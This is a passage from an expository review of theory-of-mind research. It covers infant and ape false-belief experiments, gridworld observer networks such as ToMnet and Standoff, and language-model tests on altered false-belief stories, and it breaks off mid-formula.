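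Researchers tested this limit with a robot that was red on one side and blue on the other. An agent who preferred blue saw what looked like a blue robot enter one box, then what looked like a red robot leave it and go to a second box. Only the participants saw the robot turn round inside the first box. The agent should think a blue robot is still there and reach into that box. Four-year-olds and most adults said she would. But three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked towards the second box, where the robot was. In a version only about location, they had looked at the correct place. Adults made the same looking error when the researchers revealed both colours at the start, so learning about the colours too late doesn't explain it.

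Toddlers showed a similar limit when they helped someone. In a location experiment, an adult struggled to open an empty box. If she knew that the toy had moved, most toddlers opened the empty box for her, and if she didn't know, most opened the box that held the toy. In the identity version, the toy looked like a rabbit at first, then was transformed into a carrot, either in front of the adult or while she was away. She then watched the carrot move to another box and tried to open the original box. If she had missed the transformation, she should have thought that the rabbit was still in the original box. Most toddlers opened that box whether or not she had missed it.

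Psychologists who think that infants already represent beliefs cite a study of 17-month-olds who watched a thief replace a rattling toy with a silent one. The infants looked longer when the silent toy didn't resemble the original, perhaps because they expected the thief to want to deceive the owner. Low and colleagues reply that the thief had an easier option, since a closed box held at least three other rattling toys. They also note that the conditions differed in how often the infants had seen matching toys that rattled. The second reply is more damaging, because that difference gives the infants a separate reason to look longer, whereas the first reply overlooks that infants might expect even a foolish thief to try to deceive.

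No object in ToMnet's gridworld can look like two different objects. A network that tracked registrations perfectly could therefore make the same predictions there as one that represented beliefs.

### What representing a belief would require

Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess … a ‘theory of mind’*, note that researchers don't even agree on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state. The simpler strategies above suggest how to break this question down, because they fall short of belief reasoning at different points. An observer's representation of another agent's belief should meet four criteria:

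1. It differs from reality when it should. It goes out of date when the agent misses a change and stays current when the agent sees one. It must also specify what the agent takes to be true. Perceptual access reasoning fails here because it predicts an error without saying which.
2. It can arise from sight, testimony or inference. If a friend tells Sally that the marble has moved, or she works it out from an empty basket, the representation should change just as it would if she had watched. The last-seen rule fails this test.
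3. It combines with different desires. The same belief should lead the observer to predict that Sally will approach a box if she wants what she thinks is inside, and stay away if she wants to avoid it. A rule about where people look for things covers only the first case.
4. It drives the prediction. An accurate record of the agent's belief isn't enough if the observer predicts the agent's moves from something else, such as distance.

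The list is graded, so an observer can meet some of the criteria without meeting them all. The second and third require an intervening variable, a single state that is set by many sources and used in many predictions. The evidence on testimony in infants is disputed. Butterfill and Apperly report in *Joint Action & the Emergence of Mindreading* that one-year-olds take verbal communication into account when they predict what someone with a false belief will do, but Heyes thinks novelty can explain this finding too.

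Rabinowitz and colleagues judge a model by its usefulness, so their claim about ToMnet depends mainly on the first criterion. It also depends on part of the third, because their agents have different preferred objects. Aru and colleagues object that good predictions don't reveal how a model produced them, so for them the fourth criterion matters most.

Minimal theory of mind needs the first and fourth criteria, with registrations in place of beliefs, but it doesn't require the full range of sources in the second. It can meet the third in a limited form if an observer can also track goals in a simple way. *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2016) sketches how that might work. A full concept of belief requires all four criteria and sensitivity to how an agent identifies an object. Povinelli and Vonk would also require at least one cue whose effect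 on others the observer had never seen, since the observer could in principle have learned all of these links by watching behaviour.

Critics can object that this is too much to ask of animals and infants. Nobody can tell a raven in words that its food has moved, so a test that depends on testimony would exclude ravens for lacking language. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* makes a related criticism of the false-belief task, which relies on language in its clearest versions and tests for an understanding of belief, when the dispute about animals is mostly about whether they understand seeing. Infants may fail a test because they have too little memory or self-control to show what they understand. Even adults, who have a concept of belief, looked at the wrong box in the robot experiment.

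One answer is to require several sources of belief without requiring speech. An experimenter could let a rival hear or smell hidden food without seeing it. The objection is weaker for networks, because researchers choose a network's inputs and could train it on agents that learn from messages as well as by sight. ToMnet's agents never received messages, so its results don't show whether it can represent beliefs based on testimony.

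## Test conditions that separate belief from distance, visibility and recency

An experimenter can tell whether a model relies on a cue or represents a belief only in scenes where the two lead to different predictions. For any one of ToMnet's agents, distance always predicted whether the agent could see something. Scenes that separate distance from sight are easy to construct on a small board, and each can exclude certain rules the model might be using.

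### Seven conditions on one board

Suppose an object can be in one of two places, A and B. The observed agent wants the object and has seen it at A. The agent can see any distance along a clear line but can't see through walls. A move counts as near if it happens within two squares of the agent. The conditions are:

1. Standard: the agent goes far away, behind a wall, and the object moves from A to B.
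2. Watched: the object moves from A to B near the agent, which sees the move and still has the object in view.
3. Away and back: as in the standard task, but the object returns from B to A while the agent is still away.
4. Near but hidden: the object moves from A to B near the agent, but a wall blocks the agent's view.
5. Far but visible: the object moves from A to B a long way from the agent, with nothing in between.
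6. Third place: the standard task with an empty third place, C.
7. Told: the standard task, after which the agent gets a message that the object is now at B.

The table shows where each rule predicts that the agent will go first.

| Rule | Standard | Watched | Away and back | Near but hidden | Far but visible | Third place | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | B | B | A | B | B | B | B |
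| Distance rule | A | B | A | B | A | A | A |
| First location | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Perceptual access reasoning | A | B | B | A | B | A or C | A |
| Last-seen rule | A | B | A | A | B | A | A |
| Belief | A | B | A | A | B | A | B |

The reality rule picks the object's current place, which is B unless the object has moved back. The first-location rule always picks A. Either rule can also come from a recency cue, because an observer that uses only the order of the places can pick the latest or the earliest.

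The distance rule predicts B when the agent watches the move and, wrongly, when a wall hides a nearby move. It predicts A in the other conditions.

Perceptual access reasoning predicts that the agent will choose the object's current place if the agent can see the object, and any other place if it can't. When the agent can't see the object and it has moved from A to B and back, the prediction is B. If the object has only moved from A to B and there is a third place, C, the prediction could be A or C. A message makes no difference, because the prediction depends only on what the agent can see.

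The last-seen rule predicts B in the two conditions where the agent sees the move and A in the rest. Tracking the agent's belief leads to the same predictions except when the agent hears about the move.

### What each condition can exclude

The reality, distance and first-location rules each match belief in four of the seven conditions. Perceptual access reasoning matches belief in four and, if it involves guessing, half the time in a fifth condition. The last-seen rule matches belief in six.

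Two conditions can exclude the three crudest rules. The reality and distance rules fail when a wall hides a near move, and the first-location rule fails when the agent sees a far move. Perceptual access reasoning passes both conditions, so excluding it requires a third location or a trial in which the object moves away and back. That trial is a poor test by itself, because every rule except perceptual access reasoning gives the right answer.

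A visibility cue can do better than any of the crude rules. One such cue predicts the object's current place if the agent saw the latest move, and its first location otherwise. It gets the same six conditions right as the last-seen rule. To separate the two rules, a test must let the agent see one move and miss the next. If the agent sees the object move from A to B but doesn't see it move from B to C, the visibility cue predicts A, the reality rule predicts C, and belief and the last-seen rule both predict B.

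Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment with infants included a two-place version of this sequence. That version is the last of the four events that Heyes tries to explain by novelty. Berthiaume and colleagues' small network has inputs for only one starting place and one end place, so it can't receive the whole sequence.

The last-seen rule parts from belief only when the belief comes from a message, as in the table, or from inference. Suppose the agent comes back and sees that A and C are empty, while B is a closed box. It can work out that the object is in B, but the last-seen rule still predicts A, although the agent can see that A is empty. (An object that looks like two different objects, such as the red-and-blue robot, could also separate the two, but this board has none.)

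Experimenters can separate what an agent sees from what its observer sees more cleanly in gridworlds than they usually can with infants. Heyes discusses a study in which 13-month-olds watched an animated caterpillar choose between cheese and an apple. Tall screens were meant to block the caterpillar's view of the food, but they also partly hid the food from the infants, so the infants' looking might have reflected what they themselves could see. In a gridworld, an experimenter can put a wall in front of the agent and still give the observer network the whole board. But the network also receives the wall as part of its input and can learn to use it as a cue.

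### The goggles test

None of these conditions shows how the observer infers what the agent saw. The logical problem remains, because the observer might have learned from other agents' behavior that agents behind walls don't react to changes.

In 1998, Heyes proposed getting round this problem in primate research by using a barrier that the subject knows only from its own experience, following a 1975 dissertation by M. S. Novey. In the version for infants, each infant would wear two visors during a game, one see-through and one opaque. The visors would look the same from outside except for their colour, say red and blue, and which colour is opaque would vary between infants. The infants would never see anyone else wear a visor. They would then go through Onishi and Baillargeon's procedure, with the agent wearing one of the visors while the toy moves. An infant that expects the agent to miss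 the move in a blue visor but not in a red one can't have learned this from how people in blue visors behave.

Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011), in *Do 18-month-olds really attribute mental states to others?*, ran a test of this kind with blindfolds. Some infants were given an opaque blindfold, and others a similar-looking trick one that they could see through. The experimenter put the blindfold between the infant's eyes and a toy and asked where the toy was. Later, the infants watched a puppet put a toy in the left-hand box. The agent put on a blindfold, the puppet took the toy away, and the agent took the blindfold off.

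Infants who had experienced the opaque blindfold looked first, and longer, at the left-hand box, as if they expected the agent to reach there for the missing toy. Infants who had experienced the trick blindfold showed no preference. The toy was no longer in either box, so the first group can't have been looking at where it was. Senju and colleagues stress that the infants could not see themselves or anyone else wearing the blindfolds before the test, so they had no chance to learn a rule about how people in blindfolds behave.

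Heyes calls the experiment "very promising indeed" but finds two gaps in it. First, the trick blindfold may have been less distracting, so infants in that group may have been more likely to notice the puppet removing the toy, which left them no reason to look at either box. Second, the blindfolds were pieces of fabric, often held some way from the infant's face. Most homes contain both sheer and opaque fabrics, so infants might already have known how people behave behind each kind. She therefore wants the infants to wear the visors, which should differ only in an arbitrary colour.

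*Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes an experiment in which great apes, like infants before them, passed a false-belief test that measured where they looked. The experiment did not control for learned rules about behaviour. In 2019, Kano and colleagues added a barrier that the apes knew from their own experience, and concluded that apes use such experience to anticipate what an agent with a false belief will do.

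The goggles test would not work on ToMnet. The model receives the whole board as input, never moves and never has its view blocked, so it has no experience of its own to extend to another agent. It can learn about barriers only from records of how other agents behave around them, and the test has to withhold those records. The test therefore needs an observer that also acts in the world with a limited view.

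Researchers could give a weaker test to an observer that only watches. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know? (2022)* cites an argument by Halina that treating closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier as the same kind of situation is evidence of mindreading. In a gridworld, a network might first learn that agents don't head for objects behind fog. Researchers could then let fog hide a swap for the first time. If the network predicted that the agent would go to the object's old location, it would have connected fog with the other things that make agents miss a change. Povinelli and Vonk could still answer that the network had learned about fog by watching behaviour.

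Passing either test would not rule out the last-seen rule. The goggles test shows what the observer treats as seeing, but not whether the observer would change its prediction if the agent got the same information from a message.

### Swap tests after ToMnet

Mao and colleagues compare three gridworld versions of the Sally-Anne test, one for ToMnet, one for a cognitive model called CogToM, and one in an environment with keys and doors. In all three, a target moves and the question is whether the agent will act on its old information. The designs differ more in their objects and agents than in which shortcut rules they could exclude.

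*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* used the key-and-door version to compare ToMnet with Trait-ToM. The observed agents, called actors, are programs that keep explicit beliefs about where everything is. An actor has to fetch a key and take it to the door of its preferred colour. It may see the door, go for the key, return to where it saw the door and find that the doors have swapped places. There were 32 kinds of actor, which combined four colour preferences, two ways of searching and four fields of view.

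The researchers measured how much a swap changed an actor's later path, and correlated this with the change each observer network predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean the predicted changes rose and fell exactly in step with the real ones.

| Actor's field of view | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| 5 by 5 | 0.912 | 0.932 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.850 | 0.864 |

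These correlations are high, and Trait-ToM's small advantage was statistically significant at every field of view. But they concern the amount of change, not where the actor goes, so they don't show which rule in the table of conditions either network would have matched. The swaps also varied in distance, and no reported condition had a wall hiding a near swap. A separate experiment added obstacles that the actors could observe but the observer network couldn't. This makes the observer's task harder, but a test of hidden moves needs the observer to see a move that the actor can't.

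The same paper tests the networks indirectly by using their predictions to guide an assistant. The doors swap places just after the actor, which sees only a 3-by-3 window, collects its key. The assistant sees everything and can give the actor an instruction, which the actor always obeys, but each instruction carries a penalty. Actors succeeded more often with help based on either network than alone. The best assistant using Trait-ToM performed better than the one using ToMnet, with fewer instructions.

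The assistant can help well in this task without knowing what the actor believes. It already knows where the right door is, so it only needs to predict when the actor will go wrong, which it can do with perceptual access reasoning. The right instruction is the same wherever the actor would otherwise have gone.

Some of the best-known benchmarks for models of other agents don't cover false beliefs. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) describes two. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a model watches several videos of an agent, then judges whether the agent's behaviour in a new video is surprising. The tasks concern the agent's preferences and the steps it takes towards a goal. AGENT, a similar benchmark, adds physical features such as ramps and bridges. *Standoff* cites both as evidence that ToMnet's design doesn't generalise well to test scenes unlike its training scenes. A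 model with built-in physics that inferred agents' plans by Bayesian reasoning did generalise on AGENT.

Other studies use settings beyond plain gridworlds. Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) studied an observer network that predicts a robot's behaviour. An obstacle can block the robot's view, so the robot can be close to something it can't see. *BeliefNest (2025)* introduces a simulator for embodied agents and reports that agents using it correctly infer others' beliefs in false-belief tasks. Because the simulator helped the agents, this result doesn't show what a network would learn from watching behaviour alone.

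### Competing for food behind a movable wall

The most varied controls come from a group at Vanderbilt University. *Social cognition paradigms ex machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 tasks from human and animal research that might work in a gridworld. *Standoff* turns one of them, the chimpanzee food competition, into a large set of false-belief tests. Labash and colleagues' earlier food task separated distance from sight, but nothing in it moved out of sight, so the dominant agent never had an outdated belief.

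In *Standoff*, a player and an opponent face each other across five boxes. A large treat and a small one are put into the boxes, and the treats may then be moved up to twice. The player sees all this, but an opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent then goes for the best treat it knows of and gets there first, so the player has to choose the box with the best treat that the opponent isn't going for.

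The opponent stands still during these events, so the wall changes the opponent's view without changing its distance from anything. A rule based on distance alone can't distinguish moves the opponent sees from moves it misses. The five boxes also provide the extra locations that perceptual access reasoning can't account for.

In one especially good test of this, the large treat goes into box 2 while the wall is up, and the small treat goes into box 4 in full view. Then the wall goes up again and the treats swap places. The opponent has never seen the large treat and thinks the small one is still in box 4, so it goes there and gets the large treat by accident. A player that reasons "the opponent doesn't know about the large treat, so I can have it" will lose. The player has to work out where the opponent thinks the small treat is, and take box 2.

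Michelson and colleagues sorted the trials by whether the opponent's information about each treat was true, false or missing. This gives nine combinations, each with the opponent present or absent, and 47,040 different trials in all. They trained convolutional LSTMs to choose the right box. These are standard networks that process a sequence of images and have a memory, and they had no component designed for theory of mind.

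When the training data covered every combination, the networks chose correctly at least 97% of the time. A general-purpose network could therefore choose correctly even when the opponent held a false belief. But training consisted of 5,000 batches of 256 trials, so each trial in the full set appeared about 27 times on average. The researchers say that such networks could succeed by memorising rules for particular situations.

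One experiment left some combinations out of training. The networks trained on every trial without an opponent, plus the trials in which the opponent was present and knew where both treats were. This resembles the way chimpanzees get used to the task before the real test. The networks then did poorly with opponents that had missed something. Across the experiments, accuracy on new combinations was nearly perfect when the correct choice was the same size of treat as in the familiar ones, and low otherwise.

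This pattern suggests that the networks learned which treat to take without learning what the opponent believed. If every opponent in training is fully informed, taking the small treat whenever an opponent is present is always right, so the networks had little need to track beliefs. The result is strong evidence that these networks follow shortcuts when their training allows it, but weaker evidence about networks whose training data rule the shortcut out.

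All the networks trained on other combinations struggled with opponents that had never seen the large treat and were wrong about the small one, as in the example above. The opponent goes to the large treat by accident in 34.5% of these trials, so a player that always took the small treat would be right 34.5% of the time, and one that always took the large treat 65.5%. To do much better than that, a player has to track what the opponent wrongly believes about the small treat.

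*Standoff* also includes trials in which the two treats swap places and then swap back. Even networks trained with opponents had some of their worst results on these trials. However, networks trained without any opponent also did badly when the treats swapped places, so at least part of the difficulty comes from following the treats rather than representing beliefs.

*Standoff* can't separate belief from the last-seen rule. The opponent is a program that gets information only by looking and assumes nothing changes while its view is blocked, so in effect it follows the last-seen rule. A network with a perfect score might therefore have learned to represent the opponent's beliefs or just to apply that rule.

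### Learning what an opponent has seen

A network that gets *Standoff* wrong may have failed to notice that the wall was up, to work out the opponent's belief, or to choose sensibly based on that belief. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda separate these steps in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* by building a player out of modules. Some modules handle what the player sees, believes and decides, and a matching set does the same for the opponent. When every module followed hand-written rules, the player made no mistakes. The researchers could then replace one module at a time with a neural network and see what it learned.

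The networks trained on increasingly varied trials. The simplest set had no opponent. The next added fully informed opponents, and the third added opponents that had missed a treat but held no false beliefs. The final test contained all the other cases, including false beliefs. Random choices would score 20%.

The module that determines when the opponent's view is blocked generalised worst. Players that had to learn it from the simpler sets scored only 40% to 52% on the final test. The module that turns what the opponent saw into a belief generalised well after training on the third set. This suggests that, in this task, inferring a belief from what someone had seen was easier to learn than determining what they had seen.

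This result complicates the idea that visibility is easier to represent than belief. But the way the researchers trained the module may partly explain it. In the first two sets, a player can do perfectly well without noticing the wall. Even when the researchers trained on every kind of trial, the module for the opponent's perception never fully learned the task, while the others reached at least 98%. So the problem may partly be that this module is hard to train, rather than that it doesn't generalise.

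The researchers next tried to have the player use its own experience to model the opponent. Some psychologists think people understand others this way, by simulation, putting themselves in the other person's place. The player used the same network weights for its own beliefs as for the opponent's, so anything it learned about one would apply to the other. Sharing weights did not improve the modules that located treats or formed beliefs, and only marginally improved those that made decisions.

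The player normally sees everything, so it has no experience of missing an event. In another version, the researchers therefore blanked out its view at random moments, up to half the time by the later stages of training. This helped the shared modules locate treats but did not reliably help with anything else.

This is the closest published experiment on networks to the goggles test, because the observer also acts and can draw on its own experience. But the player never stands behind the wall. The random blanking gives it experience of missing information without teaching it which objects cause this. A real goggles test would give the player two kinds of barrier that differ only in colour and let it learn by experience which one it can see through. The player would then have to predict what an opponent behind each barrier would do, without ever having seen an opponent behind either. The results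 with shared weights suggest that building the player and the opponent alike might not be enough for the player to succeed.

### Conditions missing from these experiments

A test can rule out an observer that learns a separate viewing radius for each agent only if the same agent sees a distant move down an open corridor and misses a nearby one behind a wall. *Standoff* varies the wall but keeps the opponent in place, so it provides only half of this comparison.

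Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda want future tests to distinguish beliefs that are true by luck from informed ones. If an object is moved away and back and the agent misses both moves, the agent is still right about where the object is, but only by luck. Children distinguish such cases from ordinary false beliefs, and a single score for "true belief" would not separate lucky beliefs from informed ones.

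None of these gridworld experiments includes an agent that learns of a move from a message or infers it from empty boxes, so none can separate belief from the last-seen rule. Adding accurate messages would leave another shortcut, because a network could learn to predict the object's real location whenever a message arrives. A false message would rule out both shortcuts. If the object moves from A to B while the agent is away and the agent is told it is at C, an agent that trusts the message will go to C, while the last-seen rule predicts A and the reality rule predicts B.

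## What altered false-belief stories show about language models

A written story can easily include what those gridworld tests left out. One sentence can tell a character where an object has gone, make a box transparent or establish that the character can't read the box's label. Since 2023, researchers have tested language models by making changes like these and asking questions about the story. Models that correctly predicted a false belief in the original story often still predicted it after a change that should have let the character know the truth. More recent models make this mistake less often. Researchers disagree about what the failures and the improvement prove.

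### From memory networks to GPT-4

In one of the earliest studies, in 2018, Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues gave Sally-Anne stories to memory networks, which store the sentences of a story and search them for an answer. The networks failed, and did worse when the researchers added random sentences. In 2019, Le and colleagues introduced ToMi, another set of computer-generated stories with questions. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) write in *Mind Your Theory* that ToMi generates stories less predictably, which makes it harder for a network to succeed by learning the template. GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, still struggled with ToMi.

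Interest grew in early 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well on false-belief stories as nine-year-olds. In 2024 he published a stricter version of the study, which tested 11 models on 40 new tasks. Each task combined a false-belief story with three closely matched stories in which the belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve the task. A model guessing between two answers would do this at most once in 256 tries. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, while GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

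Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues controlled the conditions in their benchmark BigToM (2023) another way, by having a language model write stories to a fixed causal plan. In this plan, an agent's perceptions shape its beliefs, and its beliefs and desires shape its actions. The researchers could then change one element, such as whether the agent notices an event, and keep the rest of the story the same. GPT-4's answers followed a pattern similar to people's.

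### One story in six forms

In one of Kosinski's stories, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. Then John comes back. Where does he think the cat is? The story can take at least six forms:

- Standard: the story as above.
- Watched: John stays and watches Mark move the cat.
- Glass: the containers are transparent, and John looks round the room when he comes back.
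- Phone call: Mark tells John about the move, and John believes him.
- Mark: the events are the same, but the question is where Mark thinks the cat is.
- Reordered: the events are the same, but the story mentions the box before the basket.

The table shows each rule's answer. The visibility cue here is whether the story says the person was away. If it does, the rule's answer is the cat's old location. Otherwise, it is the cat's current location.

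| Rule | Standard | Watched | Glass | Phone call | Mark | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Box | Box | Box | Box | Box | Box |
| First place mentioned | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Box |
| Cat's old place | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Visibility cue | Basket | Box | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Last-seen rule | Basket | Box | Box | Basket | Box | Basket |
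| Belief | Basket | Box | Box | Box | Box | Basket |

As in the gridworld conditions, the last-seen rule gives the wrong answer only when a character receives a message. The visibility cue fails in more cases, because it is wrong in any version of the story where John or Mark gains knowledge despite having been absent.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tried several of these forms on GPT-3.5. He also altered Kosinski's other main story, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the original, Sam can't see inside, so she should believe the label. Ullman measured the probability GPT-3.5 gave to each possible ending of a sentence about what the character believes. He also tested belief indirectly, using a second sentence about where John will look or, because Sam is delighted with her find, what she loves eating.

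| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability, belief sentence | Probability, indirect sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam trusts tells her the truth | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Old place | 94% | 90% |
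| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | Old place | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move | Old place | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark | Old place | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the indirect sentence about the transparent bag, where it favoured the correct answer, popcorn. Ullman had first reported a failure there too, but traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt. The effect of one extra space suggests that GPT-3.5 did not track the story reliably.

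In the altered cat stories, GPT-3.5 kept giving the cat's earlier location, even where the rule that people look for an object where they last saw it would have given the right answer. For example, Mark had put the cat in the box himself, and John looks around the room in the version where the cat is on top of a container.

Kosinski had argued that we must either accept that such models have theory of mind or doubt psychologists' tests for it. Ullman rejects this choice, arguing that we can trust a test for people and still doubt a machine that passes it, because we can consider how each probably arrives at its answers. He also thinks failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 but can't do 213 × 261, crediting it with 99% success at multiplication would be misleading, because the failure suggests that it memorised the small problems.

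Ullman tested only a few stories, but Shapira and colleagues applied his changes to Kosinski's material more systematically. When the container with the misleading label was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave the right answer only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two contents would have scored 50%, so the models were systematically following the label.

### What a failure can prove

How much a failure counts against a model depends on how often something with the ability would fail too. Let $F$ be a failure on an altered story. The failure favours the hypothesis that the model uses a shortcut by the factor

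$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(F \mid \text{general ability})}.$$

Failing an altered story is stronger evidence of a shortcut if readers who can attribute beliefs rarely fail it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shortcut fails 90% of the time. If those readers fail 5% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds that a model is using the shortcut by 18. If they fail 40% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 2.25. Ullman's multiplication example is persuasive because anyone who knows the method will rarely fail, given time and paper.

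The evidence from altered stories is less clear-cut. In 2023, Ullman called these alterations trivial, but in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn against assuming that people would get them all right. They cite an experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people also did worse on altered stories, though still much better than the language models.

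An altered story may be harder for reasons unrelated to belief, such as being longer or requiring some everyday physics. Hu and colleagues call these auxiliary demands. A reader who doesn't know what "transparent" means will get the glass version wrong, even if they understand beliefs well.

The wording can mislead too. In one story that Shapira and colleagues used, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video, and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that someone will be confused, so a reader may expect the engineer to believe the label. Children who watch dolls act out a scene don't have a narrator's word choices to interpret.

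Psychologists call this the distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular test. Some young children who fail the usual false-belief task pass versions that make fewer other demands on them. A language model could likewise have the ability but fail because a story is badly designed. This defence is uninformative if it excuses every failure, so Hu and colleagues want researchers to state a test's auxiliary demands and control for them. They also recommend testing people on the same items.

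Much of the dispute, they argue, comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose people infer mental states $M = f(A)$ from an agent's actions $A$, and a model infers $M' = f'(A)$. Saying that the model has theory of mind can mean that its answers match people's ($M = M'$) or that it computes them in the same way ($f = f'$). High scores on standard stories support the first claim, while researchers design altered stories mainly to challenge the second.

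Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot in a mirror test. Psychologists put a red dot on an animal's forehead and see whether it touches its own head when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be good for animals.

### Adding one sentence at a time

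*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) investigates which step language models miss when the container is transparent. In its version, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. If a model gets this wrong because it misses an obvious inference, stating that inference in the story should help.

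They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each, which gives 280 answers per model for every change. The percentages are correct answers.

| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
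| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, which suggests that the models didn't fail because they didn't know what "transparent" meant. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped a little, and it hardly mattered whether she looked or read first. Saying that she recognised what was inside helped much more, raising GPT-4's score from 20% to 90%. GPT-3.5 also improved, but only to slightly better than guessing.

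Pi and colleagues added the last two wordings to rule out other explanations for GPT-4's improvement. The extra sentence could have helped because it put more text between the label and the question, or because it mentioned a mental state. But a sentence of the same length about recognising the label helped much less, and so did one about visualising the contents. These tests were not in their preregistered plan, and OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 by then.

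Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 wasn't relying only on surface similarity to familiar stories, since the version it passed was no more like Kosinski's originals than the versions it failed. This supports the idea that altered stories can hide an ability. However, GPT-4 missed the step from seeing a thing to recognising it, which Pi and colleagues count as part of theory of mind, so it is hard to dismiss this step as an auxiliary demand in the way one could dismiss a gap in vocabulary.

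The successful sentence states that Anna recognises what is inside, so GPT-4 no longer has to infer what she knows. It only has to connect her knowledge with her delight. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge when the story stated it, but often failed to infer that knowledge from what the character could see.

### Reasoning models and the same alterations

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered these questions without working through them first. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested whether these reasoning models still answer correctly when the stories are altered as Ullman altered them.

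Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so they wrote a new one for each of his eight variations and reported results for seven. Each story had two questions. An answer with correct reasoning earned full marks. It earned half marks if it came close or if the model corrected it when asked to explain itself. The table shows the average score across the two questions, where 1 is the best possible.

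| Alteration | Claude, thinking on | Claude, thinking off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a false label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Character can't read | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Friend tells the truth about the box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Character wrote the label | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
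| Object sits on the containers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On all but the two stories about an object in plain view, Claude scored full marks with thinking on and averaged 0.70 with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, saying that Jake had just put the toys there.

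All the reasoning models correctly answered the phone-call story, which the last-seen rule gets wrong. Their failures on the other two cat-style stories are harder to interpret. In both, a boy called Adu puts a flower somewhere, and another boy moves it while Adu is at school. Neither story says that Adu looks around when he returns, and both end by saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could therefore answer that Adu will first look where he left the flower. Ullman's version with the cat on top of a container, by contrast, did say that John looked around.

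De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two stories require a mental picture of the room. But a story about a see-through box with a false label also seems to require one, and most of the reasoning models got that story right. Pi and colleagues' results point to a simpler possibility, that the models don't infer that someone who enters a room sees what is in it. One could test this by adding a sentence in which Adu looks around and notices the flower.

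In its summary of its reasoning about the flower on the suitcase, Claude described the story as "a classic false belief task" and applied the usual answer. Wagner and colleagues argue that tests of language models make it too obvious when belief reasoning is needed. They had models count the levels of belief involved in each question from two benchmarks, and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. Altered stories restore some of the difficulty, because a model has to recognize that the story only looks like a false-belief task.

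### Why the researchers credit robustness

De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning models find a correct line of reasoning more reliably, even when the wording is distracting, but don't think the models have acquired a new ability to understand minds. They draw on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that this kind of training mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach before training if given enough attempts. Claude's second thoughts about the shoebox fit this explanation.

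Better reliability can produce large gains on some benchmarks. In FANToM, a set of conversations in which some characters miss part of what others say, the strictest score requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly. If a model answers each of $k$ questions correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability

$$p^k.$$

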